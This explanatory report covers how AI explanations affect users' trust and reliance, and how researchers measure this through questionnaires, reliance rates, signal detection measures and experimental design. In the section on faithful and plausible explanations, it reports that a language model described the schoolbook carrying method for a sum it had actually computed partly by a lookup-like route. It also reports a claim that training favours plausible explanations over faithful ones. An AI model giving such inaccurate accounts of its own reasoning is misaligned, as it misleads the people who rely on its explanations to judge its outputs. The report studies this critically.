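# How Explanations Change Users' Trust in AI Systems, and How the Effect Is Measured

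## What trust in an AI system is and what explanations are meant to do

An explanation is a text, picture or set of numbers that accompanies an AI system's output and gives reasons for it. Designers add explanations so that the people who act on the output can judge whether to believe it. Only experiments can settle whether explanations help people judge, and the results depend a good deal on how the experimenters define trust.

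The standard example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The prediction comes with a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge that the software lacks before deciding whether to accept the prediction.

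The prediction may be right or wrong, and the doctor may accept or reject it, so the case can end in four ways.

| | Doctor accepts the prediction | Doctor rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the correct diagnosis | Underreliance: the doctor throws away a correct diagnosis |
| **Prediction wrong** | Overreliance: the software's error becomes the doctor's error | Appropriate reliance: the doctor catches the error |

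Reliance means accepting, adopting or acting on the advice. The terms in the table are common in the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), although researchers still count the outcomes in different ways. When making a decision, the doctor can't see which row of the table the patient belongs to. A good explanation would help the doctor tell the rows apart. This ability is called discrimination, and it is distinct from a general readiness to accept advice.

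### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses a definition of trust from a review of older work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. In that review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A loan officer who uses a computed credit score is vulnerable because an applicant with a good score may still default, so it makes sense to ask whether the officer trusts the score. If an error could do no harm, the question does not apply. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore concluded that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

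Other scholars have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See sorted out the competing definitions with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust belongs among the attitudes and reliance is the behaviour at the end. Workload, time pressure and the user's confidence in their own skill all act between the two. (Some philosophers use "reliance" differently, for the confidence one places in a mere object, such as a stool that has to hold one's weight.)

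Many factors come between trusting a system and relying on it, so either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A user with no alternative may rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a junior doctor alone on a night shift, with no radiologist to call, may act on a software reading of a scan while thinking poorly of the software. A questionnaire would then accurately record low trust, while a log of the doctor's decisions would accurately record reliance.

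### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Trust can be too high or too low, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid or discount advice because it comes from an algorithm.

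Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's actual reliability. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below it. Calibrated trust is not enough for appropriate reliance. Suppose the flu software answers yes or no and is right for 80 patients in 100. A doctor who knows this accepts 80 of its answers, but picks them without regard to the merits of each case. On average, the doctor will accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The doctor's trust matches the software's overall record, but the doctor makes 32 mistakes, while the software alone would have made 20.

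This doctor's trust does not vary with the case. Lee and See described such variation with two terms, saying that trust has high resolution if differences in capability produce comparable differences in trust, and high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. For example, the psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues quote, was sure that a word processor would handle simple documents well and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. People can learn such distinctions from experience. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, imagined an elderly person who goes to a medical appointment on a home robot's reminder and finds that the doctor has moved the date. After many such interactions, the person probably stops following the robot's reminders blindly.

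Calibration concerns how much trust there is, but Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues were more interested in where it comes from. They call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", or stated requirement, if it is capable of meeting it. The contract might be to predict correctly or to treat two groups of applicants alike. Trustworthiness is therefore a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the user, and either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a program with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both polished interfaces and accurate models, but a user who trusts the predictions because of the interface would keep trusting them if the model got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

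The definition suggests a test in which the experimenter measures users' trust, secretly damages the system or replaces it with one that is always right, and then measures trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's incapacity causes it, and a responsible developer of a flawed system ought to want users to have this warranted distrust.

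Users can acquire warranted trust from a system's record or from its reasoning. Similarly, people may trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or because the doctor cites respectable studies. Explanations can support trust based on reasoning, but Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues set two conditions: the user must understand how the system really reasons, and that reasoning must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning for the task. A layperson who has no such idea about an expert's task can't gain this kind of trust from even the simplest model.

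Some people think a good track record is enough to justify trusting an AI system. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, examined 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over time. Opponents of the requirement note that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands because trials support their use. Defenders reply that, while a drug's effects are often said to carry over from one setting to another, a model that beat specialists during its development can fail in a hospital with poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen largely side with the opponents where a clinician still makes the decision, partly because a rational-looking explanation can accompany a wrong result. This is a serious objection, and it applies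 to every kind of explanation in use.

### Kinds of explanation

The weighted list of symptoms in the flu example is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues produced theirs with a method called LIME. It makes many copies of the case with some features removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that more closely resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves on cases similar to this patient's, and may be of little use for predicting its behaviour on others. In radiology, the usual feature attribution is a heat map, which colours the regions of a scan by their importance to the output.

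An explanation by example would show the doctor the records and diagnoses of earlier patients who were similar to this one or whose data influenced the model in training. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the software would not have predicted flu if the patient had not had a headache.

Language models have added explanations in ordinary prose. A written rationale is a paragraph that argues for the answer. Often the same model writes both, and researchers then also call the rationale a self-explanation. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates before its final answer, and some products show it to users in full or in summary. A rationale written after the answer to account for it is a post-hoc explanation. Because a trace comes first, it can contribute to the answer, and users may be tempted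 to read it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A trace or any other explanation is such a record only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the system reached its output. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. If the judge believes the model relied on those reasons and it did not, the defendant's liberty may depend on a false explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treated plausibility as persuasiveness, which an explanation can have whether or not the model is correct, and concluded that pursuing it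 is an ethical matter.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how interpretability researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which held rough results for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done.

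An explanation can also be a bad argument for a system's answer but an informative description of the system, and this can be more useful than the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified internet discussion group messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. The explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. This was absurd as an argument about religion, but it gave readers good reason to distrust the program despite its excellent test score.

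Readers cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one, so human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Good decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to prefer the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

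The gap matters most with language models, because they write fluent explanations whether or not those explanations are faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and warned that patients could be harmed if doctors accepted such explanations unchecked. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about written explanations. They propose that people treat them as arguments to weigh rather than as reports on how the model works, but still hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

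### Why more trust is the wrong target

Explainable AI, the field that builds these methods, grew out of a concern that people would trust AI systems too little. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the observation that people will not use a model they do not trust, and cited earlier evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. Explanations therefore appealed to developers of accurate but opaque models. By 2020, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues described the idea that explanations exist to increase users' trust as a common claim in the literature.

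In 2004, Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The better statements of what explanations are for share that aim. Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to show people when a model did not deserve trust, as with the discussion-group program. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page. David Gunning's 2017 slides listed the questions that users of the programme's systems should be able to answer, including "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?"

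The flu software shows why the qualification is needed. Suppose a new explanation persuades the doctor to accept all 100 answers. Mistakes fall from 32 to 20, and accepting more answers often does improve the average when a system is usually right. But the doctor no longer catches any of the software's errors, so all 20 reach patients, up from 16. An explanation that helped the doctor reject half of the wrong answers while still accepting all the right ones would cut mistakes to 10. If the software moved to a hospital where it was right less than half the time, the persuasive explanation would increase mistakes, and neither the doctor's trust nor the acceptance rate would reveal this.

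## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by counting their decisions. Each has several measures, and an explanation can look helpful on one and harmful on another.

### Questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced what is now the most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI. It was developed for the US Air Force, before most of the systems it is now applied to existed, and a journal version followed in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system", though people can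 be familiar with a system they don't trust.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Researchers who follow them reverse the scores on the five negative items and average all twelve. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then rated the systems. The ratings fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single one.

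Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide differences between users. Suppose a doctor thinks the flu software is very good but occasionally makes a dangerous mistake, and so gives 6 to every trusting statement and 6 to every wary one. The combined score is 4.3. Another doctor, who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout, scores 4.0. Their scores are almost the same, although the first doctor has good reasons both to use the software and to check it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore want researchers to report trust and distrust separately. They cite an estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust.

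Moritz Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation scale is a newer, broader questionnaire. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements. Two are directly about trust: "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The rest are about things that might lead to trust, such as the system's competence and predictability, its developers' good intentions, and the user's experience with similar products. One of these is "I was able to understand why things happened." Almost any explanation might raise the rating for that statement, so a researcher who averaged all 19 could report more trust even if participants only felt better informed.

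Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database check each questionnaire against 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Körber's questionnaire met eight. He defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the final statements did not capture this definition, and none of them concerns what the user stands to lose. The older scale met six. According to the reviewers, its original paper neither defined trust nor reported any test of reliability or validity. Its developers had tested single words and later turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Another problem is that later researchers have reworded the statements, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, and note that few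 then check whether the questionnaire still works.

In 2018, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues published a set of measures for explainable AI. It includes a short trust scale, on which users rate whether a tool is predictable, reliable and safe to rely on, and a separate scale for satisfaction with an explanation. On the second scale, users rate whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. This last item comes closer than any in the other two questionnaires to measuring discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But it measures only whether users believe they have that ability, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could easily strengthen that belief.

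All these questionnaires measure trust in the system as a whole. A doctor who fills one in after using the software with 100 patients gives the software an overall rating, and that rating cannot show which of the software's answers the doctor believed.

### Counting decisions

Behavioural measures start from a log of what users did. The simplest is the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. If users record a first answer before they see the advice, researchers can also calculate a switch fraction:

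switch fraction = first answers changed to match the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

When the advice is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, sees a forecast of 8 days and settles on 6. The weight of advice is 0.5 because the doctor moved halfway to the forecast. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the forecast and 1 if the doctor had adopted it. If the patient goes home after 4 days, the forecast made the doctor's estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.5. In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) criticized the measure because it shows how much advice people take but doesn't measure whether they should have taken it. Measures of agreement and switching have the same defect.

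The obvious remedy is to split the log according to whether the AI was right:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all the AI's wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all the AI's right answers

Researchers do not all use the same denominator when they calculate overreliance. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides by all the cases in which the user and the AI first disagreed, whichever of them was right. Suppose a user first disagrees with the AI in 20 cases, the AI is wrong in 5 of them, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 4 of those 5. Under this formula overreliance is only 20 per cent (4 of 20), although the user accepted 80 per cent of the wrong advice they had first disagreed with (4 of 5).

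Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, and kept 22 of 729 search results, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The accuracy of final decisions was still the most common measure, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The studies were also based on three different views of what appropriate reliance is.

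Ten of them took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, comparing the user's final answer with the AI's advice without considering what the user thought beforehand. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. The other two took the dominance view, developed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which covers every case and is about whether the technology's influence on the user was good or bad.

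The same case can be classified differently under each of these views. For example, a doctor initially thinks a patient does not have flu, the software gives the same answer, and the doctor sends the patient home, but the patient does have flu. Under the traditional view, this is overreliance because the doctor ended up with the software's wrong answer. Under the appropriateness view, the case is excluded because the doctor might well have made the same mistake alone. Under the dominance view, it is "detrimental reliance". Two experiments that both report an overreliance rate of 40 per cent may therefore have counted different events.

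The 22 studies all assume that each case has a right answer known to the experimenter. Raees and Papangelis point out that much of what generative AI produces has no such answer. Researchers have not agreed on what overreliance on a draft letter, for example, would be or how to measure it.

### Comparing first and final answers

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who objected in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the traditional measures count coincidental agreement as reliance. In an example adapted from the 2022 paper, a user answers 20 yes-or-no questions without looking at the AI's advice. The user and the AI each get 10 right, including 8 questions that both get right. The user's final answers therefore match 8 of the AI's 10 right answers and, because there are only two options, 8 of its 10 wrong ones. The traditional measures would give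 this user an overreliance rate of 80 per cent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes more generally that reliance cannot be inferred from cases in which the user's first answer already matched the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues had users answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and defined two measures on the cases where the advice contradicted the first answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often users switched to the advice when it was correct, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their first answer when the advice was wrong.

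RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A user who always distinguishes correct AI advice from incorrect advice scores 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do this in practice, partly because some AI errors are random, so users cannot learn to spot them.

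Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the experimenters chose 16 reviews, half of which it had misclassified. One group saw only the software's verdicts, and the other also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had counted for and against each verdict. RAIR was 30 per cent without explanations and 39 per cent with them, while RSR was 72 per cent without them and 69 per cent with them. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR to mean that participants could recognize wrong advice quite well.

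Participants without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of the cases where it was right and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong, which suggests that they kept most of their right answers because they kept most of their answers in general. With explanations, they switched in 39 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong, so they were somewhat more selective. The fall in RSR was well within the margin of error, which supports the paper's conclusion that participants were not merely accepting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. But the rise in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance, and final accuracy was only 56 per cent with explanations and 54 per cent without, on a task where guessing gives 50 per cent.

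Looking at RAIR or RSR alone can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only feature attributions, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. They were worse at resisting wrong advice, which an experimenter who measured only RAIR would have missed.

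RAIR and RSR also require people to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may cling to their first answer, which could be why RAIR was so low in their experiment. Users who see the advice at once might accept much more of it. The measures also discard most of the data. Each participant saw eight reviews with right advice and was at first wrong about roughly half of them, so each person's RAIR rested on about four reviews, and one changed answer could move it by about 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people are steadier, but individual scores mean little in an experiment this short.

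### Sensitivity and response bias

When users become more willing to accept advice in general, RAIR rises and RSR falls, but both can rise when users get better at telling right advice from wrong. Most real changes combine the two, so it would be useful to measure them separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for a similar separation, between how often people follow advice and how well they tell cases apart. The most common tool for this is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting faint echoes on a radar screen.

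Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice, with its explanation, strikes the user as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average than incorrect advice, but their ratings form two overlapping bell curves. The user accepts any advice that seems more convincing than some threshold. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

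Nobody can observe the curves, but two rates are enough to calculate both quantities. Let H be the share of right advice that the user accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. d′ measures what this report calls discrimination, so a user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly all of it or nearly none. A user who tends to accept advice, right or wrong, has a negative c, and one who tends to reject it has a positive c.

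In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the formulas to ten datasets from earlier experiments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They counted only cases in which the user and the AI at first disagreed, so in a yes-or-no task H equals RAIR and F equals 1 minus RSR. Where an experiment had not collected users' first answers, they estimated these from a control group that had worked without advice. On average, users adopted the AI's answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, which indicates weak discrimination, and a c of about 0.6, which indicates reluctance to change answers. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and Berger and colleagues concluded that both the weak discrimination and the reluctance were problems. Four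 of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 versions and more than 50,000 decisions, but neither d′ nor c showed a clear pattern in these conditions.

The method assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which is convenient but often untested. It also fails when a user accepts all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite, and this happens often in short experiments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work for errors, uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total. A user who accepts eight right answers out of eight then scores 8.5 ÷ 9, or 94 per cent. The definition of a "hit" also differs between studies. In the 2026 paper a hit is an error caught, so a positive c shows leniency towards the AI, whereas for Berger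 and colleagues it shows reluctance to follow the AI.

### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

One more measure has come into use for explanations by language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

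The false trust rate is easily confused with the overreliance rate, which has the same numerator. The doctor who blindly accepted 80 of the flu software's answers let through 16 of its 20 errors. The overreliance rate, which is the chance that an error gets past the doctor, is therefore 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The false trust rate is 16 out of the 80 accepted answers, or 20 per cent. A patient would want to know the false trust rate, because it is the chance that a diagnosis the doctor has accepted is wrong.

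An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. An AI system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Adding explanations raises the share of right answers that a user accepts from 70 to 90 per cent, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 50 to 80 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the same user accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates from a system that is right only half the time.

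| Measure | 70 right, no explanations | 70 right, explanations | 50 right, no explanations | 50 right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 64 | 87 | 60 | 85 |
| Correct judgements | 64 | 69 | 60 | 55 |
| False trust rate | 23% | 28% | 42% | 47% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Underreliance rate | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
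| Response bias (c) | −0.26 | −1.06 | −0.26 | −1.06 |

With the better system, explanations raise the number of correct judgements from 64 to 69. The user accepts 63 right answers instead of 49, but rejects only 6 wrong ones instead of 15. The user also becomes slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong, with d′ falling from 0.52 to 0.44. The whole gain comes from the change in c, because the user accepts more answers from a system that is usually right. Accepting every answer without reading it would have produced 70 correct judgements. With the system that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour lowers correct judgements from 60 to 55.

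The number of correct judgements, the agreement fraction and the false trust rate all depend on how accurate the AI is, even if users behave the same way. Experimenters often choose the mix of right and wrong AI answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did, and their choice can affect whether an explanation appears to improve decisions. The overreliance and underreliance rates, d′, c, RAIR and RSR do not change with the mix, because each is built from rates calculated separately for right and wrong answers. Users who notice that a system has got worse may start to accept less of its advice, and these measures will then reflect that real change in behaviour.

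A low false trust rate can also make very cautious users seem better at judging answers than they are. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a user accepts only one, which happens to be right, their false trust rate is zero even though they rejected 69 right answers. Palod and colleagues recognize this and also report users' accuracy on right and wrong answers.

d′ and c together don't show whether an explanation is worth having, because that also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with 70 right answers, explanations reduce the number of right answers the user rejects from 21 to 7, but increase the number of wrong answers accepted from 15 to 24. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the user is better off with explanations. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 51 units to 55. The two effects balance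 when accepting a wrong answer is about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, based on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The paper defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, so the same acceptance rate could be reasonable for film recommendations but too high for chemotherapy doses.

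*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI systems that draw on more than one type of input, found something close to the invented pattern. Written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each type of input. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

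### How far ratings and behaviour diverge

Questionnaires cost less than behavioural logs, so it would be convenient if they could replace the logs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides the best direct estimate of how closely the two agree. Participants' ratings of their trust in an AI system and their intention to rely on it had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. This is a respectable correlation for psychology, but the ratings account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The behavioural measure also counted only agreement with the AI, so even a higher correlation would not have shown that people who reported more trust were following the right advice.

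Participants in the same experiment could consult the AI's explanations and the evidence behind its advice. Those who reported relying more on the system tended to use the explanations more, though the link was weak, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. Wary people may be more likely to check the evidence, or checking it may make people wary, but a correlation can't show which.

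Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI". The average rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. RAIR rose by nine points, but a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. In their statistical model, participants who reported more trust than others had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Both effects were small, and together they are consistent with a shift in c, since these participants followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

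## How experiments isolate the effect of an explanation

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give both the same advice, and show an explanation to only one. If trust or reliance then differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the explanation caused the difference. The size of the difference, and whether it would recur outside the experiment, depend on the researchers' choices.

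### The task

Many experiments have used a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. Often, participants read an explanation and guess what the AI will answer. Researchers hope that people who can predict an AI's answers understand the AI, and that people who understand it will make better decisions with its help.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used photographs of 24 meals. In the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and guessed whether the AI would put the fat above a certain percentage. In the other experiment, 102 people judged for themselves whether the fat was above that percentage, most of them with the AI's help. Some explanations showed photographs of four meals that the AI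 had identified as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognized.

In the proxy task, 62 per cent of participants preferred the AI that gave examples. Among those who made real decisions with explanations, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly more often with examples (63 per cent of the time) than with lists (48 per cent). The proxy task did not reveal this advantage, because participants guessed the AI's answers equally well with either kind of explanation.

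Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results differed because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations. The proxy task requires studying the explanation, but a person judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and skip the explanation. The researchers also had 11 people think aloud while making real decisions, and 8 preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made these people pay more attention to them, but 11 people are too few to confirm this.

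### The comparison groups

The decision experiment had one group with no AI, one with advice alone, and one with advice and explanations. The experimenters also set the AI's accuracy, so all four useful comparisons are possible.

| Condition | Correct answers | What an experimenter can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 46% | Whether the advice helped at all |
| AI alone | 75% | Whether people improved on the AI's answers |
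| Advice without explanation | 68% | Whether the explanation added anything to the advice |
| Advice with explanation | 74% | How people decide when they see reasons |

Advice alone accounts for 22 of the 28 percentage points gained with explained advice. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows might credit the explanations with much of that gain. It is also sobering that a participant who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75 per cent, the AI-alone figure.

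Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, criticize an earlier experiment for not testing an AI prediction without its explanation. In that experiment, five anaesthetists judged patients' risk of low blood oxygen better with an explained prediction than without AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues included a condition with the prediction alone when they studied professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. The analysts were right 77 per cent of the time without AI, 82 per cent with a risk score, and between 81 and 83 per cent with the score and one of three kinds of explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone, and they raised the average time per purchase from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67. Meaningless explanations, added as a control,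 left accuracy about the same.

Experimenters often omit the AI-alone condition. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 451 experiments on people working with generative AI, and only 54 of them measured the AI alone. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In those 54, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

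Researchers who have answers from people alone and from the AI alone can also calculate the best score anyone could reach by choosing between them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* does this for three published experiments. In one on fake hotel reviews, the best possible score was barely above the AI's own, so no explanation could have helped people beat the AI by much. In another, on law-school admission questions, there was plenty of room for improvement, but explanations brought no significant gain. The original researchers suspected overreliance. The reanalysis compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepted the AI's answer just as often, but always in the most favourable cases. This decision-maker came close to the best possible score, so participants lost little by accepting too often and much more by accepting in the wrong cases. The main calculation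 favours the ideal decision-maker by assuming, in effect, that it knows which answer is right, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusion.

### The AI and its errors

Experimenters can use a real model or write the AI's answers themselves, which lets them control its errors. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI about as good as people at predicting which university students would drop out. Real models trained on their data were right more than 95 per cent of the time, so participants could sensibly have accepted every prediction. The researchers instead wrote the AI's 15 predictions in advance and made 4 of them, chosen at random, wrong.

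Random errors have no pattern for an explanation to reveal. Spillner and colleagues' explanations listed the three facts about a student that best fitted the prediction, so when a prediction was wrong, the explanation showed the facts that made it look most plausible. Buçinca and colleagues also simulated their AI, but they put visible mistakes in its explanations. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the AI displayed photographs of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Without help, participants judged fat content no better than if they had guessed, but they could see that the AI had misidentified the food. Experimenters who write explanations therefore decide in advance how much those explanations can help, and an experiment whose explanations contain no clues to the AI's mistakes can't show that explanations in general fail to expose errors.

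Researchers can also get more errors by deliberately training a poor model. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) rejects this approach because the model's errors and explanations would be unlike those of any system good enough to use. The study instead controlled which cases participants saw, as Schemmer and colleagues did with the hotel reviews. The errors are then real, but participants may see far more of them than ordinary users would.

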